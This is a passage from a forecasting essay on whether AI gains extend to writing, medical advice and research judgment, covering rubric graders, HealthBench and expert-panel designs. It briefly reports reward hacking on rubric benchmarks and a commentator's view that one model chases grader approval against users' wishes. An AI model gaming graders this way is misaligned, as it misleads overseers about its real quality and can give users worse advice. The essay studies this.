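Readers and editors both prefer the second version to the first, so early on readers' votes look like a good substitute for editors' judgment. But readers also prefer the third version to the second, while editors do not. A company that had trained only on readers' votes, or on the scores of a model grader with the same tastes, would have no reason to stop at the second version.

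More votes wouldn't fix this. The untrained readers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study barely agreed with each other, scoring between 0.07 and 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The trained writers scored between 0.41 and 0.67. A large public poll averages out random disagreement but keeps any preference that most voters share, such as a liking for smooth prose, so it would precisely measure popular taste rather than the quality of the writing.

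Another problem with Arena, a website where the public votes between anonymous answers from two models, is that it ranks models only against each other. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, GPT-5.5 was ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 on GDPval in April 2026 but ranked only seventh in Arena's text category, where Claude Opus models held the top places. We can't tell from either result how professional editors would have voted.

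However, the gap between readers and experts fell from nearly 39 percentage points to under 7 after fine-tuning. Smooth prose can sway experts too. One writer in the study, after learning which passages were AI's, worried about having looked "primarily for just readability". Expert preference is still a better measure of good writing than public preference, but a panel should ask judges for their reasons and check whether those reasons change over time.

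### The panel someone would have to pay for

None of this is a repeated expert series for writing. Someone would have to commission one soon, because the baseline should use models publicly available on 31 December 2026. A proposed design follows.

The main part would cover edited nonfiction (reports, explanatory articles and opinion pieces of about 1,500 words). Every writer, human or AI, would get the same brief, source documents and style guide. At each date, experienced editors would compare 200 pairs of pieces and choose the one in each pair they would rather publish. A smaller part would do the same for legal drafting, with practicing lawyers as judges. A clerk would first check the citations and report invented cases separately, because those are easy to look up and the lawyers are meant to judge the argument.

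The organizers would need to commission new human texts, forbid the use of AI and ask to see drafts, because published newspaper articles may contain AI prose. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) analyzed 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 with AI-detection software, which flagged about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated. In a manual check of 200 flagged articles, 96.5% of the authors hadn't disclosed any use of AI. If the panel's "human" texts included AI prose, the win rate would move toward 50% for reasons unrelated to quality.

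They could then keep the human texts secret and reuse them in 2027 and 2028, so that only the AI texts change. At the later dates, editors should also judge some of the 2026 AI texts again. If those texts do worse than they did in 2026, the editors' standards have risen, perhaps because people have grown tired of the style. General readers should judge the same pairs, which would cost little and show whether the two groups' judgments are diverging.

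The AI must be a general model given ordinary instructions. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that fine-tuning on one author's books can make a large difference, so the organizers should report results for specially tuned models separately.

The cost can be roughly estimated from GDPval, where a professional's time, at median wages, was worth an average of $361 per task and $86 per review. At those rates, 200 human texts and three rounds of 200 comparisons would cost about $124,000. Well-known editors would charge more, but an AI company or a research foundation could easily afford the total.

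### Three forecasts

The baseline is not yet known. Existing results range from 17% for short literary imitations by 2024 models to roughly 74% wins or ties for office work in general. A reasonable guess for edited nonfiction is 40% (proposed), but anything from 20% to 70% would be unsurprising. The thresholds are therefore gains in log-odds, which forecasters can convert to percentages once the baseline is measured.

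| Expert win rate at the end of 2026 | Needed at the end of 2027 (+0.4) | Needed at the end of 2028 (+0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 36% |
| 30% | 39% | 49% |
| 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% |
| 60% | 69% | 77% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% |

If the first result is above 70%, the organizers should commission a second set of texts from more distinguished writers and use those as the starting point, to leave room for progress.

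With 200 comparisons at each date and a 40% baseline, gains of 0.4 and 0.8 are about two and four times what chance typically produces. All the probabilities below are proposed.

| Question | Date | P(yes), widening | P(yes), stall | Belief in widening after a yes | After a no | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited nonfiction gains at least 0.4 | End of 2027 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 59% | 39% | 0.03 bits |
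| Edited nonfiction gains at least 0.8 | End of 2028 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 71% | 26% | 0.15 bits |
| Legal drafting gains at least 0.8 | End of 2028 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 67% | 25% | 0.12 bits |
| Edited nonfiction gains at least 0.14 per doubling of METR's coding horizon | End of 2028 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 76% | 30% | 0.16 bits |

**Edited nonfiction.** The 2027 question gives only an early indication. Even Ruthenis allows a one-time gain from model graders, and better pretraining or transfer from coding could add to it, so a supporter of the stall view should consider a yes nearly as likely as a no. That one-time gain should have run out by the end of 2028. On the widening view, two more years of grader training should easily be enough for a rise from 40% to 60%, or about 0.8 in log-odds. GDPval's best expert-judged score rose by about 1.0 in log-odds between autumn and December 2025, though ties counted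 as successes and formatting may explain some of the rise.

The widening probability isn't higher than 0.75 because companies may neglect writing even if their graders work well. Epoch AI's writer counts around 1.7 million US software engineering jobs at a median of $133,000 a year, and about 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000. Total wages are therefore about nine times as high in software as in writing.

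**Legal drafting.** Both sides should expect more progress here because there's more money in law. People who hold the stall view should also give progress a higher probability because part of a good legal argument is easy to check, such as whether the lawyer found the right statute, dealt with every element of the claim and answered the other side's main point. A grader could judge those correctly without being able to recognize a persuasive brief. This makes legal drafting a slightly weaker test than nonfiction, but still useful if companies neglect journalism.

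**Writing relative to coding.** At METR's recent pace, the coding horizon would double about 5.6 times in the two years, so a gain of 0.8 in writing would be 0.14 per doubling. By the rough conversion from Claude Opus 4.5's results, writing would then be improving about a third as fast as coding. Measuring writing against coding allows for a general slowdown, since writing would need to gain only 0.42 if the coding horizon doubled three times. The stall view's probability is lower here because transfer from coding would help writing most when coding is improving quickly, and writing would then need a larger gain.

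The last question overlaps heavily with the second, so a forecaster shouldn't multiply their Bayes factors as if they were independent. If nonfiction gains 0.9 while coding doubles nine times, the second question resolves yes and the last resolves no. That outcome doesn't count against the widening view.

It would count against the widening view if editors' preference for the AI's articles went from 40% to no more than 45% by the end of 2028, while coding performance doubled at least five times and general readers liked the articles more every year. Supporters of that view could still say that companies had neglected writing, unless companies had openly spent those two years training their models to write. The stall view would be in trouble if editors' preference reached 50% at the end of 2027 and 60% or more a year later, with their standards unchanged. Its supporters could attribute the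 gains to transfer or to imitating good books, but they would have to give up the claim that AI's writing had stopped improving. If the figure rose to 52% in 2027 and was still 52% in 2028, the answer to the first question would be yes and the answer to the second would be no, which is close to what Ruthenis predicted.

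## Forecasts for medical advice

Unlike writing, medicine already has a large test that experts designed and AI companies regularly use. Hundreds of doctors have helped OpenAI write down what a good answer to a health question contains, and AI models now outscore doctors on the resulting tests. But an AI model grades the answers, so the forecasts also need evidence that doesn't come from a grader.

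### How doctors' criteria become a score

OpenAI made HealthBench, the set of 5,000 conversations on which Gunjal and colleagues tested their rubric-trained model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create it, and it has about 48,000 criteria. GPT-4.1 is the grader.

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer should avoid, and

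score = (points for all criteria met, including negative ones) ÷ (sum of the positive points).

The model's overall score is the average across conversations. In an invented example, a father asks how much paracetamol to give his feverish two-year-old.

| Criterion | Points | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Asks how much the child weighs | +8 | met |
| Lists signs that the child needs a doctor | +7 | met |
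| Explains how long to wait between doses | +5 | unmet |
| Recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for children | −9 | met |

This answer scores (8 + 7 − 9) ÷ 20, or 0.30. Without the aspirin, it would score 0.75, even if it recommended ten times the right dose of paracetamol, because no criterion covers the dose.

OpenAI checked the grader against doctors' own verdicts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the grader agreed with doctors 55% to 75% of the time, the same range as agreement between one doctor and another. The doctors' agreement was not a very demanding standard for the grader to match. In 22.5% of cases, doctors who judged the same criterion for the same answer were split. They marked 77% of criteria as met, so two doctors marking criteria at random at that rate would have agreed about 65% of the time. By this rough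 calculation, the doctors were only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Differences in strictness between doctors accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while 81.8% came from the particular case or from chance. Replacing a few harsh judges would therefore barely reduce the disagreement.

### Scores since 2025

In HealthBench's first results, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60, up from 0.32 for the company's August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Grok 3 scored 0.54 and Gemini 2.5 0.52. Doctors who wrote answers without AI scored below the September 2024 models, but they could improve those models' answers by editing them. By April 2025, unedited answers from o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored the doctors.

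OpenAI released a harder successor in April 2026. HealthBench Professional has 525 cases in which a clinician, not a patient, asks for help. Three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases, according to *HealthBench Professional*. The score includes an adjustment for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) notes, because longer answers can sway a model grader. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the first results:

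| Answers from | Score out of 100 | Lead over physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with web access and unlimited time | 43.7 | |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | +15.3 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | +4.4 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | +2.2 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 46.2 | +2.5 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | +3.3 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | +0.1 |
| xAI's Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | −7.6 |

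GPT-5.4 scored only 1.9 points above GPT-5, while OpenAI's workspace for clinicians, which includes a search of the medical literature, added another 10.9. The table probably understates how much the models have recently improved, because OpenAI picked cases that its current models found difficult, and about a third came from doctors who were looking for weaknesses. That selection lowers the scores of whichever models the doctors were testing.

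In June 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant, which is available to free ChatGPT users, does about as well as the company's latest frontier models on a combination of health tests that includes HealthBench Professional.

The physicians' low score is a poor measure of their medical skill. OpenAI points out that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers. *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, reports that its experts' answers averaged 94 words, against 200 to 500 for typical AI answers. When a rubric gives points for every useful thing an answer mentions, a doctor's 94 words will score lower than a thorough page of text. A length adjustment reduces the longer answer's advantage but can't add points for advice that the doctor left out as unnecessary.

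### Errors that cost no points

The tenfold overdose in the invented example resembles a real test result. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) used another model to insert a single error, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, into each of a set of AI answers to medical questions. They then scored both versions with the same rubric and grader. In one pair, a hundredfold overdose did not change the score.

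Twelve clinical reviewers (doctors, medical students, physiotherapists and a pharmacist) checked a sample of 117 pairs. In about 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet on HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third medical test, the original and the damaged version most often tied. Counting each tie as half a win, the original won 59.9% of the time on HealthBench, where chance would give 50%. On HealthBench Professional, the result was close to chance. Its rubrics have only about two criteria per question, compared with more than eleven on HealthBench, so an error has fewer chances to lower the score.

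Farrow and colleagues inserted these errors deliberately, and real AI mistakes may be easier to spot. Nobody had confirmed that the original answers were correct. But ties were also the most common result when two other models did the grading, so the weakness doesn't seem to come from one bad grader. Doctors can write a criterion in advance for an error they expect, such as telling someone with chest pain to wait, but they can't list every wrong number an answer might contain.

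The experiment also offers some support for the widening view. Farrow and colleagues took 380 of the tied pairs and had a program look up each medical claim online. The program flagged the inserted error in about 78% of the pairs. But it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those claims were actually wrong. A company that kept false alarms low would have a much better grader for medical facts.

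### When the same kind of rubric trains and tests the model

If the training rubrics have the same gap as the test rubrics, an error that loses no points in the test also loses none in training. Suppose a company trains a model with thousands of rubrics like the one for the feverish child. The model learns to ask about weight and list warning signs, but the training doesn't penalize wrong doses. The company then tests the model on questions that weren't in its training, using rubrics that the same doctors wrote in the same way. The model's score goes up, but its doses may be no better than before.

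Testing on new questions is a good safeguard in mathematics because the answer key is right for new problems too. In medicine, it stops a model from relying on memorized answers but doesn't remove a gap that all the rubrics share. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes training on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and testing on the other 1,000. *RubricsTree* (2026) describes training and testing on the same subset of HealthBench, on the grounds that doctors strongly agreed about its criteria and that these are "unambiguous". But these are the consensus criteria that Borgohain and Mariathas studied. Doctors agreed that the criteria were important but disagreed in more than a fifth of cases about whether an answer had met them.

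*Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) reports the oddest result. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, trained on easier HealthBench questions with rewards from its own grading, then beat o3 on the hard ones. The score doesn't show whether it gave better medical advice than o3 or had learned to score points without giving better advice, a form of reward hacking that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines on HealthBench.

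*Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that models trained with its rubrics also did better than models trained with other rubrics on CSEDB, a medical test with different data, tasks and criteria. This makes it less likely that the models learned only the quirks of HealthBench. But both tests score answers against lists of criteria, so the models may have learned to satisfy rubrics in general.

### What doctors prefer

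A doctor who compares two complete answers can object to anything in them, including a dose that no criterion mentions. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a comparison of this kind. Physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and the internet but no AI. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 answers from humans and models and rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and older models. The panel also found that GPT-5.5 Instant less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for information it needed.

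This is better evidence for AI than any rubric score, and it makes a pessimistic view of today's medical chatbots hard to defend. It's less useful as a baseline, because OpenAI doesn't give a win rate or say whether the judges knew which answers came from AI. The judges may have been able to tell from an answer's length anyway. OpenAI also works with more than 260 physicians whose feedback informs how ChatGPT answers. If the judges came from the same network, they may have been rating how well the model had learned their own preferences.

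Before ChatGPT for Clinicians launched, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations and rated all but about 28 of its answers (99.6%) safe and accurate. We don't know how another doctor's answers would have done on the same test.

### What happens to the people who ask

A good answer from an LLM doesn't help a patient who never gets it. To test whether people get good answers, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 British adults and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios to imagine happening at home. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed unanimously on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

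The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly an internet search. They collected 600 responses from each of the four groups. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
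| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. About a third of the conversations never mentioned a relevant condition, and even when one came up, participants often left it out of their final answer. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition. The chatbot groups chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

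The transcripts suggest how this happened. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of those were correct, so participants had to choose from mostly wrong suggestions. When two participants described nearly the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

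Neither exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures well. This is a problem for any company hoping to train AI on simulated patients, which would be the cheapest way to produce millions of practice consultations.

All three models were old by the time the study came out. OpenAI says it has since dealt with some of the problems, according to KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). The same report describes a study from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, in which chatbots treated 52% of emergencies as less serious than they were. OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people use ChatGPT. One of Bean's co-authors, a family doctor, writes in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain.

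Medical training may greatly affect how much people benefit from a chatbot. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students know which symptoms to mention and can recognize a sensible suggestion. The comparison with Bean's participants is loose, though, because the cases and models differed.

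Evidence from real patients is more limited. Google tried its medical chatbot AMIE on 98 patients before their appointments at a Boston hospital. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, the supervising clinicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, though they flagged one invented statement and clarified five cases. The study had no comparison group (Live Well News, *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients*, 2026).

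The largest trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Kenya (health workers with three years of training) to work with or without an AI that commented on their notes. It enrolled 9,691 patients. Expert reviewers were more likely to approve of the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group, with odds about 1.7 times as high. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that AI lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

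Experts judged the care to be better, but patients did not measurably benefit. This doesn't show that the experts were wrong, because most patients in primary care get better anyway, and the researchers cite an estimate that detecting modest differences in hospitalizations and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. A forecast about patients' health by 2028 would therefore probably resolve as "no significant difference" under both the widening view and the stall view.

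### Advice that time will check, and advice that it won't

Medicine is a mixed case because some medical judgments can be verified, but only after a delay. If a chatbot suggests that a swollen calf might be a blood clot, an ultrasound can confirm or rule that out the same day. A company with access to medical records could collect thousands of such cases and train on the confirmed diagnoses, without using a model as a grader. Some clinical work can be checked right away. *InclusionMed* describes PhysicianBench, a test in which AI agents work with electronic health records. A program checks whether the record ends up in the right state, while rubrics cover the reasoning.

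A woman of 82 with an irregular heartbeat, who has fallen twice this year, might ask whether to take a blood thinner. The drug would make a stroke less likely and dangerous bleeding more likely. If she declines it and has a stroke, that doesn't prove the advice was bad, because nobody can observe what would have happened if she had taken it. A grader can check whether an answer correctly states the average risks from clinical trials. It is much harder to judge whether the advice balances those risks well for someone who has fallen twice and fears a stroke more than anything else.

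If the widening view is right, AI should improve at both kinds of question. If the stall view is right, it should keep improving at questions like the one about the calf but level off at questions like the one about the blood thinner. A single win rate for "medical advice" would combine the two kinds, so each needs a separate win rate.

Doctors can probably judge uncertain choices as consistently as other questions. Borgohain and Mariathas found that genuine medical uncertainty had no effect on how often doctors disagreed about an answer, but missing information multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5. The judges should therefore get a full description of the patient, including their medication and wishes.

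### Three forecasts

The forecasts need one set of questions that doctors and a model grader both judge. A proposed design uses 400 questions from patients, half with a diagnosis that later tests confirmed and half about uncertain choices. Practicing physicians with no ties to AI companies would write the human answers. Human and AI answers would have the same 250-word limit, so that length doesn't sway the judges or reveal who wrote an answer. Without knowing which answer was which, other physicians would then choose the one they would prefer their own patient to receive. A pharmacist would check doses separately, since a tired judge can miss a misplaced zero.

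In December 2026, a third group of physicians would write HealthBench-style rubrics for the same questions and keep them secret, because HealthBench Professional is public and future models may have trained on it. The organizers should use a grader they can store and run themselves, since a company might withdraw its model before 2028.

The best public models on 31 December 2026 would set the baseline. A reasonable guess for the overall expert win rate is 65% (proposed), since OpenAI's panel already preferred AI answers but making the answers equal in length should shrink AI's lead. Anything from 50% to 85% would be unsurprising. If the first result is above 80%, the organizers should ask specialists to write new human answers. The thresholds for preference are again gains in log-odds, and all the probabilities are proposed.

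| Question | Date | P(yes), widening | P(yes), stall | Belief in widening after a yes | After a no | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric score rises at least 5 points, but physician preference gains less than 0.2 | End of 2027 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 30% | 57% | 0.04 bits |
| Rubric score rises at least 10 points, but physician preference gains less than 0.3 | End of 2028 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 20% | 60% | 0.09 bits |
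| Physician preference on uncertain choices gains at least 0.6 | End of 2028 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 70% | 30% | 0.12 bits |

**Rubric scores rise but preference doesn't.** With a baseline win rate of 65%, the second question resolves yes if, for example, the rubric score rises from 55 to 65 while the win rate stays below about 71%. The stall view predicts this split, but the split's probability is only 0.40 because both conditions have to be met, and because better diagnoses could raise the overall win rate even if advice on uncertain choices got no better. On the widening view, a yes should be rare, but it could still happen if doctors stop noticing improvements once the answers are very good, or if a company's lawyers make its chatbot too cautious to be useful.

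An economic or technical slowdown would not explain a yes answer well, because if training had stopped working in general, the rubric score would have been flat as well. A no answer is more ambiguous because it could mean that preference rose or that neither measure did, so the organizers should publish both numbers.

With 400 comparisons at each date, chance typically shifts the measured gain in preference by about 0.15. The 2028 threshold is twice that, but the 2027 threshold is not much larger than 0.15, so the first question is only an early warning.

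**Uncertain choices.** A gain of 0.6 would take the win rate from 60% to 73%. The threshold is lower than the 0.8 for nonfiction because doctors' rubrics have been available for training since 2025, so models may already have made some of the easy gains. Even so, 0.6 is nearly three times the typical chance error for 200 comparisons. Companies have a strong commercial interest in health, but the widening view's probability is slightly lower than for nonfiction because physicians' preference may already be high. On the stall view, a yes would need transfer from other tasks or better pretraining, and the probability of 0.30 allows for either.

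The last two questions overlap, because a large gain on uncertain choices would make an overall gain below 0.3 unlikely. Their Bayes factors therefore shouldn't be multiplied. If preference on the diagnostic half rises by 0.8 while preference on uncertain choices stays flat, AI is still getting better at medicine, but not at the part that no later test can check. Supporters of the widening view would find that pattern harder to explain than a flat result on both halves.

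A repeat of Bean's study with the models of 2028 would matter more to the public than any of these questions, and someone should run it. But it would be a weak test of the two views. Suppose the question is whether people with a chatbot choose the right course of action at least 10 percentage points more often than a control group. If the probability is 0.60 under the widening view and 0.50 under the stall view (proposed), the answer would provide less than 0.01 bits of information about which view is right. The doctors had agreed on the right choice in every scenario, so a program can check participants' choices, and success would depend mainly on whether the chatbot asked good questions and people paid attention to its answers.

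## Forecasts for research proposals and research judgment

Research, like medicine, is partly checkable. A program can check a finished proof or time a piece of code, but no program can determine which of ten questions a laboratory should work on for the next six months.

AI is improving very quickly at the checkable part of research. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, all in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. This comes close to the exception Ruthenis made for AI solving mathematics. But it is little evidence about graders, because checking a proof doesn't require taste.

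METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), has the same limitation. METR gave people eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 to help. People with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But METR had chosen the problem, and timing the script was enough to check the result. To separate the widening and stall views, a forecast has to cover the earlier stage of research, when somebody decides what to try.

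### METR's two judgment tasks

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, which extended METR's time horizons, also included some tasks of this kind. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI for METR's own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments, and METR compared their performance with humans'.

Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful and that the models scored arguments less well than people did. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on test design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the same two findings.

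The two accounts can both be true. "Borderline above the bar" describes how well a model did at the task, and a model can do passably without producing a design a busy researcher would adopt. Neither account explains where METR set the bar, so a forecast shouldn't use that wording as a threshold.

A count of useful designs would also be a poor measure, because it depends on how many designs the staff read. If each design had a 5% chance of being useful, the chance that none were useful would be 36% for 20 designs and less than 1% for 100. A question about whether METR will find any AI-designed test useful by 2028 could therefore resolve yes just because METR tried more designs.

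The move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in one year is some evidence against the view that research judgment has already stopped improving, but it doesn't show that model graders caused the improvement. There are also few judgment tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

The philosophy task is relevant to the dispute because model graders also have to score arguments. If models score arguments worse than people do, a company that used a model grader to train another model to argue well would be relying on a worse judge than a person. But a grader doesn't have to be as good as a person, because random mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of attempts. Consistent mistakes are a much bigger problem. If a grader consistently overrates confident prose, the model in training will learn to sound confident.

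### A research planner trained with rubrics

The strongest direct evidence for the widening view comes from an experiment in which a fairly weak grader was good enough. Goel, Hazra and colleagues, in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), trained a model to write research plans. The method turns published papers into training material:

1. A language model reads a paper and extracts the research goal, along with a rubric for judging plans to reach that goal.
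2. The model in training sees the goal but not the rubric, and writes a plan.
3. A frozen copy of the same model, from before the training, marks the plan against the rubric.
4. Reinforcement learning makes plans with high marks more likely.

A model can learn from a copy of itself because the copy has a rubric, and grading a plan with a rubric is easier than writing one. Suppose a study will test whether an AI tutor helps children who have fallen behind in reading. The rubric might require the plan to compare the tutored children with similar children who spend the same time on ordinary exercises. A model may not think of that comparison, but it can easily check whether a plan includes it.

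Human experts then spent 225 hours evaluating plans for machine learning research. They preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals and approved 84% of the rubric criteria.

The experts' comparison is much better evidence than a rise in a rubric score. They compared the same model before and after training, so a newer base model can't explain the difference. The reward came from a model grader, but human experts confirmed the gain. Writing machine learning research plans therefore met these forecasts' definition of a trainable task, at least for this model and this amount of training.

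How far that extends is less clear. The trained model, a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, was small by the standards of leading commercial models, so it had plenty of room to improve. Its opponent was its former self, not a researcher. A preference of 70% corresponds to a gain of 0.85 in log-odds. If the original model's plans had won 20% of comparisons with researchers' plans, a gain of that size would bring the figure to about 37%. (This assumes that the gain carries over from one opponent to another, which it may not.)

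Ruthenis could also accept the result as his fixed-size gain. Goel and colleagues extended the method to medical research and new preprints and found relative improvements of 12% to 22%, but a jury of AI models did the judging in those tests.

A rubric taken from a finished paper is also mostly limited to that paper's ideas, so a plan with a cleverer approach could lose points for leaving out steps it doesn't need. Expert approval of a criterion confirms that it is sensible, but doesn't show that the rubric would give credit for a better approach.

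Models outside the laboratory may have learned to please graders. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. This is one commentator's impression, and he doesn't identify the training behind it, but the behavior he describes is close to what the stall view predicts for research plans.

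### Ideas before and after somebody tries them

Goel's experts read plans but didn't carry them out. Two studies by Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang of Stanford show how much that can matter.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers who study language technology. Of these, 49 wrote a research idea, and 79 reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The AI ideas came from a system that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language model rewrote all the ideas in the same style so that the phrasing wouldn't reveal who wrote them.

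Reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the researchers' ideas, with an average of 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84, but slightly less feasible. However, the researchers did not submit their best ideas. Most had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it only around the top 43% of their past ideas.

The reviewers also hardly agreed with each other, scoring about 56% on a measure of agreement where chance gives 50%. A grader trained to imitate such reviewers would learn mostly noise.

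In the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas that Si and his colleagues had assigned to them at random. Each spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a four-page paper about it. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure compared: novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. About twenty projects on each side are too few to show that the human ideas were really better. The larger drop in scores for the AI's ideas is the more reliable finding.

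These results are old and come from one area of computer science. Models have improved greatly since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a 2026 study that collected only reviewers' ratings would have the same problem, however good the model.

### Why a proposal can please reviewers and still fail

A research proposal's flaws may become obvious only when someone tests it. For example, a proposal might be to make a chatbot more accurate by translating each question into three other languages and comparing the answers. The idea sounds fresh, and a reviewer can imagine why it might work, but a test could show that asking the question four times in English helps just as much. Other proposals depend on data that turn out not to exist, or on an effect too small to detect with the money available.

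Human proposals fail in these ways too. AI proposals may lose more because AI systems can generate many candidates and keep only the most attractive. Si's system produced about 4,000 rough ideas per topic, most of them duplicates, and a language model ranked the rest.

To estimate the effect of selecting ideas by their ratings, suppose an AI writes 200 ideas and submits the one a reviewer would rate highest. Each rating is the sum of how well the idea would work and how good it looks on paper for unrelated reasons. Among the AI's ideas, both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

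| | Rating on paper | Actual quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best-looking of the AI's 200 ideas | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| A researcher's only idea | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The AI's idea looks much better on paper than the researcher's, but half of its lead over the AI's average idea comes from how good it looks rather than how good it is. When somebody carries out both ideas, the researcher's is slightly better. Nobody cheated or trained the AI to impress reviewers. Reinforcement learning with a grader selects far more aggressively, over many thousands of attempts, so the gap between how good ideas look and how good they are could grow.

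This differs from the problem at the center of the stall view, because the graders might match the experts perfectly and the experts would still be wrong about which ideas will work. A forecast about research therefore needs to measure both how well the graders match the experts and whether the ideas work.

### Letting the AI do the whole project

If AI agents also carried out the projects, researchers could test many more ideas. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly.

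Two cases are very few, and authors who have already answered a question their own way may be hard to please. Still, the agents didn't fail for lack of programming ability, which suggests that the remaining difficulty was deciding which experiments to run and how to interpret them.

Anthropic's research seems to have a similar division of labor, at least for now. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's finding that human researchers remain in control and that most of the acceleration comes from using AI as an assistant. Staff with access to the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, but overall progress is only about twice as fast as before. Staff may overestimate their own productivity, and writing code faster doesn't reduce the computing power that experiments need. Slow human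 judgment is another possible explanation, but METR reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks, and it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

Some users already find AI's research suggestions valuable. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom thezvi quotes, had Google's new Gemini models run an experiment on how well different AIs write detective fiction. She says they sometimes suggested things to explore next that she hadn't thought of. This is encouraging, but Si's AI ideas received the same kind of praise before anyone had tried them.

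### Forecasts of a superhuman researcher

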